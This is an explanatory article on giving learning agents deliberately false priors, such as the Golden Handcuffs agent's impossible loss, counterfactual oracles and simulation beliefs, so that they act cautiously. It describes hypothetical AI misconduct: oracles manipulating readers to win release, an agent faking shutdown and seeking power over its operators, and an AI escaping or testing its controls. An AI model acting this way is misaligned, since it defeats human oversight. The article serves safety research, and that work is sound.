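# Deliberately misspecified priors as a way to make learning agents cautious

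## What is a deliberately misspecified prior, and what would count as caution?

A deliberately misspecified prior is a set of starting beliefs that a designer gives to a learning agent but does not share. The term comes from Bayesian statistics, where a learner starts with weights on different hypotheses about the world and revises them as evidence comes in. Designers usually try to make these weights as accurate as they can. In a small line of work in AI safety, the designer instead builds in an expectation of some severe loss that will never occur, hoping that the agent will hold back from actions it knows little about. The main recent example is the "Golden Handcuffs" agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026).

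Bayesian learning is meant to correct mistaken beliefs, so the agent may eventually lose a false belief that protects people. But if it keeps that belief, it may never learn to do anything useful.

### Hypotheses, evidence and expected reward

Take a coin that is either fair or weighted so that it lands heads three times in four. Each possibility is a hypothesis. Someone with no reason to favour either might start by giving each a weight of 0.5, and these starting weights are the prior. The likelihood of a result is the probability that a hypothesis gives to it: heads has likelihood 0.5 if the coin is fair and 0.75 if it is weighted. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior weight by the likelihood of what happened, then divides by the total so that the weights again sum to one:

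posterior weight = (prior weight × likelihood) ÷ (sum of the same product over all hypotheses)

After one head, the products are 0.375 for the weighted coin and 0.25 for the fair one. Dividing each by their sum gives the posterior weights, 0.6 and 0.4. Because the rule only multiplies and rescales weights, a hypothesis that starts with zero weight stays at zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* likewise notes that surprising evidence can sharply raise confidence in a hypothesis unless that confidence started at zero.

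A standard Bayesian agent averages over its current posterior to find each action's expected reward, then picks the action with the highest. Suppose a bet pays 1 on heads and nothing on tails. After that first head, the probability of another is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.65, so the bet's expected reward is 0.65.

In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies learning from rewards, the agent repeatedly chooses an action and gets back an observation and a number, the reward. A hypothesis is now a whole candidate environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any history and action. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, write the update for such an agent as

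w(ν | history) ∝ w(ν) × ν(o₁r₁ | a₁) × ν(o₂r₂ | a₁o₁r₁a₂) × …

where w(ν) is the prior weight of environment ν, the letters a, o and r stand for actions, observations and rewards, and ∝ means that the agent then rescales the weights to sum to one. The agent's own choices contribute no factor to the product. Only what the environment returns counts as evidence, and this matters a good deal once an agent starts declining to try things.

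### Two meanings of misspecification

Researchers call a prior misspecified in two quite different situations, and the difference affects whether evidence can ever put the agent right.

In economics and statistics, "misspecified" usually means that the learner's hypotheses don't include the truth. Esponda and Pouzo (2026) define it this way in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*. Under mild conditions, the posterior still concentrates on the hypothesis with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. This divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of an observation's true probability to its probability under the hypothesis. Suppose a coin is fair but the learner considers only heads probabilities of 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. After enough tosses, the learner becomes almost certain of 0.6. If the only options are 0.25 and 0.75, they fit equally badly, and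 the learner swings forever between near-certainty in one and near-certainty in the other.

A prior is truth-excluding if it gives the true environment zero weight. No amount of evidence can lead an agent from such a prior to the truth, and sometimes even the closest hypothesis it allows is of little use. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an introduction to a rival theory of learning, describes a sequence of one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. A learner who assumes independent tosses of a biased coin ends each block giving a probability of about two thirds to the side that just came up, which will not appear at all in the next block.

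A prior is also misspecified if it includes the true environment but gets the weights wrong. In *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021) study an agent that updates from one prior while its environments come from another. They note that over a very long run, any positive weight on the true environment, a "grain of truth", is enough. Over a short run, the size of the error matters. They show that the error reduces the expected reward of Thompson sampling over H steps by at most 2H² × B × TV. In Thompson sampling, the agent draws one hypothesis at random from its posterior and acts as if it were true. B is the largest possible gap between the average rewards of different actions, and TV is the total variation distance between the two priors, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign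 to any event.

The Golden Handcuffs agent's prior includes the truth, since it gives the true environment μ a positive weight, w_μ. But it also gives weight to environments that give a reward of −L, a large loss, although real rewards always lie between 0 and 1. Cohen and Hutter's earlier agent was a milder case. Its prior allows a reward of zero, although real rewards always stay above some small positive number. Both rewards are impossible outcomes, meaning that the designer knows the true environment never produces them, yet the agent's prior gives them positive probability.

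If an agent's list of hypotheses includes the truth, its forecasts about the results of its current behavior come to match reality, but its forecasts about actions it never takes can stay wrong indefinitely. Economists see the same pattern in self-confirming equilibrium, where, as Esponda and Pouzo explain, people can have a correct model of a game and still hold false beliefs about moves that nobody makes. Including the truth is also hard in practice, because an agent that runs on a real computer cannot represent a world more complex than itself. Its list therefore very probably omits the exact truth, whatever the designer intends. A designer who adds an impossible loss to a practical system may well end up with both kinds of misspecification.

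### The designer's beliefs and the agent's

Whether it is a mistake to give an agent beliefs that its designer does not share depends on whose beliefs a prior expresses. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) address this question in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*. They define how badly an agent has failed by comparison with a world in which nobody deployed it, averaging over a prior. In an appendix, they observe that many authors read the prior as the agent's beliefs, a distribution that the designer gives the agent. The prior is then "simply an algorithmic component chosen by the designer", and it makes little sense to score the agent against it, because it is part of what is being evaluated. Marklund and colleagues therefore use their own prior to represent the designer's uncertainty and score the agent against that.

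Other work also makes this separation. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) had already treated randomness in the environment as expressing the designer's uncertainty. In experimental design, *A Bayesian-Geometric Reading of Classical Model-Based Optimal Design* (2026) considers a teacher who plans an experiment for a student to learn from, where the teacher's prior over the true parameters can differ from the student's.

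Once the agent's prior, A, can differ from the designer's prior, D, choosing A becomes a design decision, which is not the same as recommending false beliefs. The designer wants the A that leads to the behaviour with the highest expected value, calculated with probabilities from D and values from the designer's own preferences.

There is a strong argument for setting A = D. If the agent's reward captures exactly what the designer wants, and the agent can work out the best policy, then an agent with the designer's own beliefs already does what the designer would choose. A false prior could at best do equally well. It can therefore help only if one of those conditions fails, and the reward is the most likely to be wrong. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), another paper by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, describes the usual problem, which is that the designer's preferences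 are hard to write down, so the agent optimises a proxy reward that only approximates them. An agent with accurate beliefs will then pursue the proxy accurately, even where it departs from what the designer wanted. If those departures tend to occur in unfamiliar situations, an agent that falsely expects losses there could leave the designer better off.

*Confidence and Organizations* (2026), an economics paper, formalizes the same idea. In its "belief design problem", a principal, such as an employer, chooses the beliefs of the agent who will act on the principal's behalf. An agent whose beliefs match the true probabilities is the best choice only if the expected gap between the action the principal wants and the true state is the same whatever signal the agent receives. Otherwise the principal does better with an agent whose beliefs are wrong in a suitable direction. Over- or underconfidence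 about a signal is quite different from fear of an impossible loss, but in both cases accurate beliefs may not serve the principal best when the agent's aims differ from the principal's.

Such an agent also doesn't have to reason badly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, subjective Bayesians permit any prior whose weights are coherent, and a prior that includes an impossible loss can be coherent. Objective Bayesians also require other things, including freedom from bias, and would presumably object. But they would be objecting to the beliefs themselves, which the designer does not hold.

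### What caution means

Cohen and Hutter want an agent to take novel sequences of actions only when it is quite sure that its model of the world extends to them. Caution in this sense means refusing or deferring an action because past evidence is a poor guide to its consequences. An agent needs no special prior to refuse an action that has led to low reward a hundred times. When a cautious agent defers, a mentor (a trusted person or policy) can act in its place.

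*Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the distinction with an experiment. The researchers trained agents on images of handwritten digits. Ten of the actions named a digit and earned a reward of 1 if right and 0 if wrong, while an eleventh, in effect a request for help, always earned 0.25. They then showed the agents pictures of clothing, for which no digit is a sensible answer. An agent that relied on a single neural network's reward estimates chose the help action less than 2% of the time, because the network usually estimated a higher reward for at least one of the digits.

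The cautious agent used many networks trained on the same digits, whose predictions agreed on familiar images and differed on strange ones. In its most cautious setting, it repeatedly sampled 20 of these networks and improved its policy against whichever gave the worst result. It asked for help 89% of the time when shown a single item of clothing and 68% of the time when shown a single handwritten letter. The letters it still tried to name mostly looked like digits, such as o, s and z. On ordinary digits, it asked for help about 2% of the time and stayed at least 96% accurate. This selectivity is as much a part of caution as the refusals are. The result depended on the set-up, and requests for help fell to 29% when the agent had to guard against the worst case across all the clothing images together.

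Mohammedalamen and colleagues wanted caution to emerge from learning, without task-specific safety information, and they did not use false beliefs. But they stress that planning for bad cases produces caution only if the agent's uncertainty is large for unfamiliar things and small for familiar ones. The same condition applies when a designer uses the prior to make an agent cautious.

### A familiar action and a novel one

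Suppose an agent has two actions available. The familiar one pays 0.8, and the agent has taken it so often that no real doubt remains. The novel one pays 1 unless something goes badly wrong, in which case it pays −99. Let p be the probability that the agent gives to the bad case. The expected reward of the novel action is

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−99) = 1 − 100p

which beats 0.8 only if p is below 0.002, or one chance in 500. In truth the loss never occurs. The novel action would pay 1 every time, so each refusal costs the agent 0.2.

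The figure of −99 matches one setting of Ebtekar and Cohen's construction, which they describe as squeezing the real rewards into the top sliver of the range that the agent considers possible. If that sliver is one hundredth of the range, rescaling so that real rewards run from 0 to 1 puts the bottom of the range at −99.

The agent's caution comes mostly from the size of the loss. If the worst imaginable reward were 0, the novel action would be worth 1 − p, and the agent would refuse it only if p exceeded 0.2. The impossible loss makes that threshold a hundred times lower. In general, a penalty of size L puts the threshold at 0.2 ÷ (L + 1), which is 0.02 for a penalty of 9 and 0.0002 for a penalty of 999.

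The refusal depends on both the prior and the agent's decision rule, which must react strongly to a small change in the prior. Suppose an agent gives weight 0.997 to a harmless environment and 0.003 to one in which the novel action always pays −99. If it maximises expected reward, it values the novel action at 0.7 and refuses it. If it uses Thompson sampling, it draws the harmless environment 997 times in 1,000 and takes the novel action each time. The bound of Simchowitz and colleagues would lead one to expect this, since a small dose of false pessimism shifts the prior only slightly, and such a shift barely changes how Thompson sampling behaves.

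A designer may want an agent to refuse an action that yields a reward of 1, because the action could cause harm that the reward signal fails to register. For example, an agent might discover that tampering with its own reward sensor yields a steady 1. The designer would much prefer that it had stayed with the familiar 0.8. A reward of −99 cannot occur, but in the agent's prior it stands in for the harm that the proxy reward leaves out. If the novel action is simply a better way of doing the job, refusing it loses 0.2 with no benefit. The agent cannot tell these cases apart, and the designer often cannot list them beforehand.

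### When caution is principled

A prior under which every action except standing still leads to −99 would easily make an agent refuse to act, but the agent would be useless. To call an agent's caution principled, we should be able to state a condition in advance for when it will refrain. This condition needs both the threshold of 0.002 and a reason to expect p to be above it for actions that past evidence supports poorly and below it for actions with a good record, without anyone going through the actions by hand. Ebtekar and Cohen prove roughly this kind of condition, using a precise mathematical definition of novelty.

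There should also be a limit on how much the agent loses by being cautious. In the example, N refusals lose it at most 0.2 × N, and less if a mentor sometimes takes the novel action on its behalf, so limiting the loss means limiting N. If the agent would keep refusing forever, there is no such limit.

Lastly, an account of the agent's caution should explain how it ends or why it lasts. An agent that refuses the novel action collects no direct evidence about it, so p can fall only through indirect evidence. A mentor might try the action and get a reward of 1. Or the dangerous environment in the agent's prior might also give an occasional −99 after the familiar action, in which case each 0.8 the agent receives from that action lowers p. If only the novel action is dangerous in that environment, rewards of 0.8 from the familiar action don't change p, no matter how many the agent receives.

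## Which false beliefs have designers proposed to give an agent, and why?

One proposal for making an agent cautious is to have it believe it could suffer a loss that is actually impossible. Most of the other false beliefs that people have proposed have little to do with caution. Some are meant to keep an AI from manipulating its users, or to make it treat humanity well out of self-interest. In ordinary reinforcement learning, where false beliefs have been used longest, researchers use them to make agents bolder.

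### Acting as if a miracle had happened

Stuart Armstrong, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, considered how a designer could make an AI behave as though some event X were almost certain, even though the designer correctly believes X is almost impossible. He assumed that the AI is much smarter than the designer and knows everything the designer knows, and he required it to react sensibly when X doesn't happen.

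Deceiving such a machine looks hopeless. Armstrong's answer was to leave its beliefs accurate and change its utility, the number that represents how much it values an outcome. Imagine a signal travelling down a wire through a noisy gas. It will almost certainly arrive intact, but there is a minute chance that the random motion of the molecules will erase it and put another signal in its place. Armstrong calls this a thermodynamic miracle, and assumes that the AI can neither cause one nor make one more likely. The designer then gives the AI a utility that equals some constant C in every world where the miracle does not happen, whatever the AI does there. Where it does happen, the AI has an ordinary utility u. The expected utility of an action a is therefore

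P(no miracle) × C + P(miracle) × u(a)

where u(a) is the utility the AI expects from a if the miracle happens. To compare two actions, a and b, subtract one total from the other. The first terms cancel, leaving

P(miracle) × (u(a) − u(b))

Multiplying this difference by the probability of the miracle shrinks it but cannot change its sign. If the miracle has one chance in a billion and a scores 0.7 more than b when it occurs, a's total is higher by 0.7 billionths, so an agent that always picks the action with the higher total picks a. The AI therefore ranks its actions exactly as it would if it were certain of the miracle, whatever the size of C.

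The assumption that the AI cannot influence the miracle is essential. If its actions could change the probability, the expected utility of action a would be C + P(miracle given a) × (u(a) − C), and the AI would have a reason to cause the miracle when it expected utility above C and to prevent it when it expected utility below C.

In Armstrong's example, the signal is a 100-digit binary code that switches on a second AI. Any other code makes the second AI erase itself. The designers send the right code, but the first AI cares only about worlds in which the gas scrambled it. A random 100-bit string matches the code with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the first AI acts as if the second will almost certainly never start. The code then arrives unchanged, as the first AI expected all along. The only world it still cares about is one where the gas overwrote the code with an identical code. If the chance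 of the gas scrambling the code is one in a billion, such a world has a prior probability of about 8 × 10⁻⁴⁰, but any positive probability is enough. The first AI now acts as if that had happened, and takes the second AI into account as an ordinary agent would.

The agent knew beforehand that it would almost certainly have to backtrack like this. This does not deter it, because in nearly all the worlds where it backtracks, nothing it does matters to it.

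A designer could in principle make an AI act on almost any belief by changing what is at the far end of the wire. Armstrong admitted that it would be hard in practice to define a miracle and to keep the AI from affecting it. One commenter pointed out that the gas might scramble only the meaningless digits after the code. That would also count as a miracle, but it would leave the code intact, and the AI would again have an ordinary world to care about. The definition therefore has to specify exactly where and when the noise strikes.

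Strictly speaking, this agent has no false prior for evidence to correct, so evidence cannot make its odd behaviour fade. Beliefs and utilities are partly interchangeable here, and a commenter on Armstrong's *Utility vs Probability* wondered whether people might mistake an agent with different values for one with false beliefs.

### An oracle that expects no readers

Armstrong mainly applied the trick to oracles, AIs that only answer questions. Even an oracle with no other access to the world can affect it through its answers. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) gives the example of asking about future risks. People want a warning that helps them avoid the danger, but an oracle that seeks the answer most likely to come true has a reason to phrase its warning in a way that brings the danger about. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes that at least one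 possible answer would persuade people to release the oracle, and that release would bring it the highest possible reward.

An oracle that thought nobody would read its answer would have no use for persuasion. Armstrong and O'Rourke get this behaviour with an "erasure event", which happens at random with some small probability. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer. If there is one, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system waits to see what happens in the world, compares this with the answer and pays the oracle for accuracy. The reward is

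I × R

where R is the score for accuracy and I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. This is the thermodynamic miracle again, with erasure as the unlikely event and C set to zero.

They use a proper scoring rule for R, which is a score whose average is highest when the forecaster reports the true expected value. A common example is the negative squared error. Since the oracle can earn a score only after an erasure, its best answer to a question about a quantity F is the expected value of F in a world where nobody sees the answer.

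They tested this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the forecasts were erased, the first company made a profit of 25, the second 24, and so on down to 0. Public forecasts were partly self-fulfilling, so the actual profit was 70% of this undisturbed figure plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 after an erasure made 7.8 after a public forecast of 6. The network's error on erased forecasts fell to zero. Its error on public forecasts could not, because it had learned to predict undisturbed profits. Even with perfect training, its public forecasts would be too low by 30% of the undisturbed figure, for a mean squared error of about 19. For the company with an undisturbed profit of 6, a public forecast of 10.5 would have come true exactly, so an oracle rewarded for accurate public forecasts would have had an incentive to give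 it.

The drawback of this safety is that the answers describe a world slightly different from the one in which people read them. The oracle also learns only when its answer is erased, and someone must then be able to score that answer. Asking whether a medical treatment works is useless unless people test the treatment after an erasure. They also cannot put the same question to a second oracle when the first one's answer is erased. The first oracle could foresee this and predict a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer, which would bring back the influence that the design was supposed to remove.

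Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle correctly believes that an erasure may occur, since erasures do occur. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a design in which they happen only in the "planning world", the model that the system uses to choose its answers. This is closer to a deliberately misspecified prior, because the designers make the system plan with a model they know is wrong. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains why either version should work. If the oracle's reward depends only on the imagined world where no one reads the answer, the actual world has no effect on that reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the actual world.

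Armstrong recommended that any oracle whose design allows it should, by default, act as if no one will read its answers. This approach fails when accuracy is defined by how readers react. For that case, he suggested isolating the first reader and having the oracle act as if a nuclear bomb will go off before that person can talk to anyone else. The oracle would still have a motive to influence that reader, but not to reach the wider world through them.

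The false belief removes a motive for harm, which is possible only because the designers know which motive worries them. It does not make the agent cautious in the sense of holding back when evidence is thin. The oracle still answers unfamiliar questions as readily as familiar ones.

### The agent that could not believe in an assassination

A designer could also install a false belief directly and make it impossible to dislodge. Armstrong imagined an agent that assigns zero prior probability to President Kennedy ever being assassinated. Put in charge of security in Dallas, it would have sent the Secret Service home. After the shooting, it would have dismissed the films as fakes, the witnesses as deluded, and the body as a twin's or an actor's. It would have concluded that a vast plot was hiding the fact that Kennedy was alive, and that even the rival conspiracy theories were part of it, since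 they all agree that someone killed him.

Over time, the agent would start to behave more normally. Its attempts to expose the plotters would all fail, and it would stop waiting for one of them to confess. It would believe the plotters had faked everything so well that the next document or witness would support the assassination too. If it kept investigating, it would come to think a miracle more likely than a perfect, undetectable conspiracy. For example, it might suppose that Lee Harvey Oswald fired and missed, and that the president's head exploded at the same moment from unrelated natural causes. A world with one such miracle might contain others, so the agent would look for them and find none. It would probably conclude that there had been a single, unrepeatable miracle that left no physical trace.

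By then the agent would still have its zero prior, but this would make no practical difference because its predictions would be almost the same as those of someone who accepts the ordinary story.

Bayes' rule brings this about, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the agent starts out thinking a conspiracy is a billion times more likely than the miracle. Even good conspirators slip up, so the agent gives them a 90% chance of passing each new check, but it expects every check to support the assassination if the miracle happened. Each check that supports the assassination multiplies the odds in favour of the conspiracy by 0.9, and after about 197 such checks the miracle is the more likely explanation.

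Because the agent's prior excludes the truth, Esponda and Pouzo's result implies that its beliefs will drift towards whichever hypothesis best fits the evidence. Unlike the learner with only two wrong hypotheses about a fair coin, the Kennedy agent considers enough hypotheses to find one that matches the truth in every future prediction. A more capable agent would presumably find it sooner. A designer therefore can't rely on one false belief to control the agent forever, since the agent can escape the belief's influence while still holding it.

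An agent may be most dangerous when it has only partly investigated its false belief. An agent that investigates only a little has few occasions to act on the belief, and a very thorough one has neutralised it. An agent between these stages believes in an extraordinarily competent secret conspiracy and might act on that.

### Changing the future without changing the past

The Kennedy agent goes wrong because its false belief is about something that has already happened and left a lot of evidence. Armstrong instead wanted the oracle to believe falsely that nobody will read its answer, while keeping nearly the same beliefs about everything before the answer. Its beliefs about what comes later can change, and usually should, since the world will develop differently if people read the answer.

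Giving an oracle a false belief is difficult because the oracle may infer a cause for what it believes. If it is convinced that nobody will read its answer, it might infer that its operators have died or that the company has closed, and its forecasts would then describe a world after some disaster. Armstrong proposes routing the answer through a process that is truly random, or at least one that the oracle cannot predict, such as a noisy wire or a quantum event. If pure chance destroys the answer, the oracle has no reason to infer that something happened to its operators.

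He calls this a scrambling point. In the Kennedy story, two different pasts, one with an assassination and one without, lead to the same future. The oracle's designer needs the reverse, one past that can lead to two different futures. If the oracle is clever enough to trace the supposed noise back to its causes, the false belief will also distort its beliefs about the past.

Once people have read its answer, an oracle that expected no one to read it is stuck with a belief that events have contradicted, much like the Kennedy agent. Designers can reset the oracle between questions, but they could not so easily reset an agent that has to keep working.

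The fear of an unfamiliar action can meet Armstrong's requirement. If the agent imagines an environment that differs from the real one only in what would follow that action, its account of the past is correct, so it has no need to invent conspiracies to explain away evidence.

### Beliefs about living in a simulation

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses the idea that an AI might believe it lives in a computer simulation, and behave well in case whoever runs the simulation rewards good behaviour. Almost no evidence could refute that belief. The reading-group summary *Superintelligence 13* lists this idea, "anthropic capture", among the book's methods for controlling what an AI can do, alongside physical isolation and limits on its abilities.

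In Bostrom's account, the effect depends on the AI's goal. If the goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, with twice as many counting as twice as good, the AI will mostly ignore the chance that it is simulated, because its choices could produce far more paperclips in the real world. An AI with a modest goal, such as making 45 virtual paperclips, could achieve it in either kind of world, so it has no reason to disregard simulations.

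Suppose an AI thinks it may be in a simulation run by someone who rewards only cooperation, so that cooperating there is worth 1 and rebelling is worth 0. In the real world, an AI with modest goals gets 0.9 if it cooperates and 1 if it rebels. It does better to cooperate whenever it gives the simulation a probability above one in eleven. The paperclip maximiser has the same payoffs in a simulation, but in the real world it makes 10³⁰ paperclips by rebelling and 10¹⁰ by cooperating. It cooperates only if it gives the real world a probability below about 10⁻³⁰. Believing that it may be simulated therefore restrains an AI only if its gain from rebelling is limited. Ebtekar and Cohen's construction meets this condition because its true rewards are bounded.

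Florian Dietz, in *controlling AI behavior through unusual axiomatic probabilities*, proposed hard-coding into an AI a high prior probability that it lives in a simulation, along with a view of what the simulators want. Whatever its actual goals, the AI would then look after humanity for its own benefit. Dietz argued that some probabilities cannot come from experience and that people take them for granted. Evolution set these probabilities in humans so that we don't fall for Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for money and promises a huge return, hoping that its size will outweigh its improbability. An AI need not have the same probabilities, so its designers could choose them.

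Dietz's example has an endless series of simulators, each living in a simulation run by the next. The AI would treat people well in the hope that its simulators would treat it well, just as those simulators hope for the same from theirs. The intended rule is tit for tat, in which each party returns the treatment it receives. Dietz hoped this rule would be a Schelling point, an option that agents choose without communicating because they expect others to choose it. The agents would have to follow timeless decision theory, under which an agent chooses as if it were also settling the choices of others who reason the same way.

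The attraction was that the designers wouldn't have to define "treating people well", because the AI would have its own reasons to find an interpretation that its simulators would accept. The AI would still need goals complex enough to make it value its survival. Dietz thought this version was "probably full of bugs" but that the general idea might be useful.

One commenter warned that once an AI learns enough about the world, the best explanations consistent with its false beliefs might be very weird. Even a belief about simulation, which concerns only what lies behind the world, could lead to odd conclusions about ordinary things, because an AI that took it seriously would think about the simulators' motives, the limits of their hardware and the chance of bugs. Dietz replied that the beliefs were not actually false, only different from human ones and impossible to check, and that some strange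 behaviour was intended. The important question was whether the unexpected effects would outweigh the planned ones.

That reply seems inadequate, because a prior can be deliberately misspecified without being provably false, as long as the designer does not share it. The belief is also a poor one to install by Armstrong's test, since it concerns where the whole world came from and so affects what the agent believes about the past as much as about the future. It is hard to see how anyone could estimate the unexpected effects in advance.

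Another commenter pointed to Bostrom's discussion, which Dietz recalled as an interesting aside and not as a proposal to give an AI such beliefs. The same commenter asked whether an AI's axioms might change as it developed, as people's seem to, and why it needed to believe in an endless series of simulators when one might do. Another participant suggested that if the AI really were in a simulation and escaped, a belief in just one simulator would no longer restrain it, whereas an endless series would always have another level above. Dietz confirmed that this was the reason, and added that a single level would put the AI in a unique position and would probably be harder to write as an axiom.

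The commenter who had asked about a single simulator also worried that if the AI misbehaves and nobody shuts the simulation down, it will learn that either there is no simulator or the simulator doesn't object. If the AI starts out 90% sure of a simulator who punishes each offence with probability one half, ten unpunished offences reduce its confidence to under 1%. An endless series of simulators doesn't help if none of them ever reacts, so the belief protects people only as long as it deters the AI from testing it.

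The last objection was that an infinite series of simulators might be logically impossible, as the commenter said the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky believes. If it is, a sufficiently able AI might prove it. The AI could then malfunction because it had accepted a contradiction, or realise that its designers had imposed the axiom and correct it. A designer who wants a false belief to last should at least choose a consistent one. It is also unclear how to hard-code a belief into a system that learned its beliefs from data, though researchers have since tried implanting false beliefs in language models.

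### Unrealistic optimism

Reinforcement learning researchers have long given agents optimistic false beliefs. A learner that always takes the action that looks best may settle on the first tolerable one it finds and never discover a better one. One way to prevent this is to make it overestimate the value of actions it hasn't tried.

The classic example is R-max, an algorithm that Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz analysed in 2002. As *Learning to Coordinate Efficiently* (2011) describes it, the agent begins with a model containing all the real states plus one fictitious state. It assumes that every action in every state pays the maximum reward and leads to the fictitious state, where it will receive that reward forever. *The many faces of optimism* (2008) uses a similar fictitious state and calls it the "Garden of Eden".

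The agent initially marks each combination of state and action as unknown, and records the reward and next state whenever it tries one. Once it has enough data on a combination, it marks that combination as known. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the agent's measured averages then replace its optimistic guesses for that combination. The agent recomputes its plan using the measured averages for known combinations and the optimistic guesses for the rest.

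Suppose an agent can choose between a familiar action that gives a reward of 0.8 and a novel one whose reward it doesn't know. If it discounts future rewards by a factor γ of 0.99 per step, receiving the maximum reward of 1 forever is worth 1 ÷ (1 − γ), or 100, while taking the familiar action forever is worth 80. R-max assumes the novel action will earn the maximum, so it tries that action until it has enough data to estimate the reward. If the reward is 1, the agent stays with the novel action. If it is only 0.3, the agent goes back to the familiar one, having lost 0.5 on each trial.

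*MDPs with Unawareness* (2010) explains why this works. At each stage, the agent either earns close to the best possible reward or has a high probability of learning something new. A finite world has only so much to learn, so the number of poor steps is limited. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that Brafman and Tennenholtz proved near-optimal performance after a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

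*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) applies this argument to a descendant called QR-Max, for tasks where the reward depends on the history as well as the current state. If the agent's plan falls short of the best by more than a chosen margin ε, it must have at least a probability p of reaching something unknown within H steps. The number of such shortfalls is therefore at most on the order of (H × U ÷ p) × log(U ÷ δ), where U is the total number of trials needed to make everything known and δ is the allowed chance that the guarantee fails. This bound can be very loose. With rewards up to 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and a margin of 0.1, H is 53 and p is 0.005, so the first factor is about 10,600 times U.

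Optimistic initial values are a simpler method that needs no fictitious state. The agent keeps a running estimate of each action's value and starts every estimate too high. Suppose it starts both actions at 2, considers only immediate rewards and moves an action's estimate halfway towards each reward it receives. It takes the familiar action first, which pays 0.8, and that estimate drops to 1.4. The novel action now has the higher estimate, so the agent tries it. It settles on the novel action after a few more rounds if that action pays 1, but gives it up after two tries if it pays 0.3. Had both estimates started at 0, the agent would have kept taking the familiar action after its first reward and never tried the novel one.

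Designers can make an agent optimistic about rewards that do not exist. In *The many faces of optimism*, the Garden of Eden may give a higher reward than any in the real environment, and the method's guarantee requires this imaginary reward to be large enough. Ebtekar and Cohen instead use an impossibly bad outcome. Both constructions widen the range of rewards that the agent considers possible, in order to control how it treats what it hasn't tried.

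But evidence corrects optimism more easily than pessimism, because an agent that expects a high reward from an untried action takes it and sees the result, while one that expects disaster avoids the action and keeps its false belief. Optimism therefore reliably helps an agent learn, but it is a terrible policy wherever one mistake can be fatal, because R-max will try a dangerous action as readily as a harmless one. Its guarantee doesn't protect against this, since it compares the agent's plan only with the best one available from its current position. By that measure, an agent in an inescapable trap makes no further errors.

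## How does expecting an impossible loss keep an agent from novel actions?

R-max tries unfamiliar actions because it assumes that anything unknown gives the maximum reward. The Golden Handcuffs agent avoids them. Its real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but its prior allows a reward of −L, so it expects that it could lose far more than it could gain from an unfamiliar action. Ebtekar and Cohen pair the agent with one or more mentors, who do all the deliberate exploring and also take over when the agent's prospects look bad.

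The agent judges its prospects by a weighted average of future rewards, which Ebtekar and Cohen call the value:

V = expected value of (1 − γ) × (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

Here r₀ is the next reward, r₁ is the one after that, and γ is the discount factor. Multiplying by 1 − γ keeps values on the same scale as rewards, so a constant reward of 0.8 forever has a value of 0.8, and a constant reward of −99 forever has a value of −99.

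### Who acts at each step

The following rules determine who acts at each step t. V* is the value of the agent's best available plan, averaged over all its hypotheses.

1. If a mentor is partway through a stretch of exploration, the mentor carries on.
2. Otherwise, if V* is −1 or lower, a mentor acts for this one step.
3. Whatever V* is, there is also a probability η(t) that a random mentor takes over for the next H(t) steps.
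4. If no mentor has taken over, the agent takes the first action of its best plan.

Ebtekar and Cohen set η(t) to t^(−1/3) and H(t) to ln t ÷ (6(1 − γ)), so the stretches of exploration become rarer but longer. The share of actions that mentors take shrinks towards zero, though this can take a long time. If γ is 0.99, an agent near its millionth step has a 1% chance at each free step of starting a stretch of about 230 steps, so mentors still take about 70% of the actions. Near the billionth step, they take about a quarter.

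Real rewards are never negative, so V* can reach −1 only because of the impossible loss. Suppose the agent assigns probability p to a loss of L that starts now and never ends, and otherwise expects the maximum reward. V* is then 1 − (L + 1)p. If L is 99, V* falls to −1 when p is 0.02.

If an agent can choose between a familiar action worth 0.8 and a novel one that looks dangerous, the value of its best plan, V*, is 0.8, so it takes the familiar action and no mentor needs to step in. The mentor is needed when even the best plan looks dangerous. This can happen when something unprecedented has just occurred around the agent, because its usual actions are then no longer reliably safe either.

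Mentors have to explore because an agent that only maximises expected reward may never discover a good strategy. Ebtekar and Cohen note that the opposite approach is worse, because an agent that is sure to learn the best policy in every environment must eventually try every finite sequence of actions, including ones it cannot recover from. The Golden Handcuffs agent learns about new strategies by observing what happens while a mentor is in charge.

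The agent also plans as if no mentor will ever take over, since V* is the value of a plan it carries out itself. This resembles Armstrong's oracle, which answers as if nobody will read what it writes. Ebtekar and Cohen compare it to an agent that plans as if its off-button will never work. Such an agent has no reason to protect the button. But if it learned that its operators would scrap a machine that kept running after someone pressed the button, it might pretend to shut down. Pretending could reduce its reward, so it might try to persuade the operators to change their plans, or seek power over them. Ebtekar and Cohen expect their agent to be more robust because the handover depends on the agent's internal predictions, so a mentor can step in when something unexpected goes wrong.

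### Squeezing the real rewards instead

A designer can get the same behaviour without adding a negative reward to the prior. The prior allows rewards from 0 to 1, and the designer squeezes the real rewards into the top of that range:

squeezed reward = 1 − (1 − r) ÷ (L + 1)

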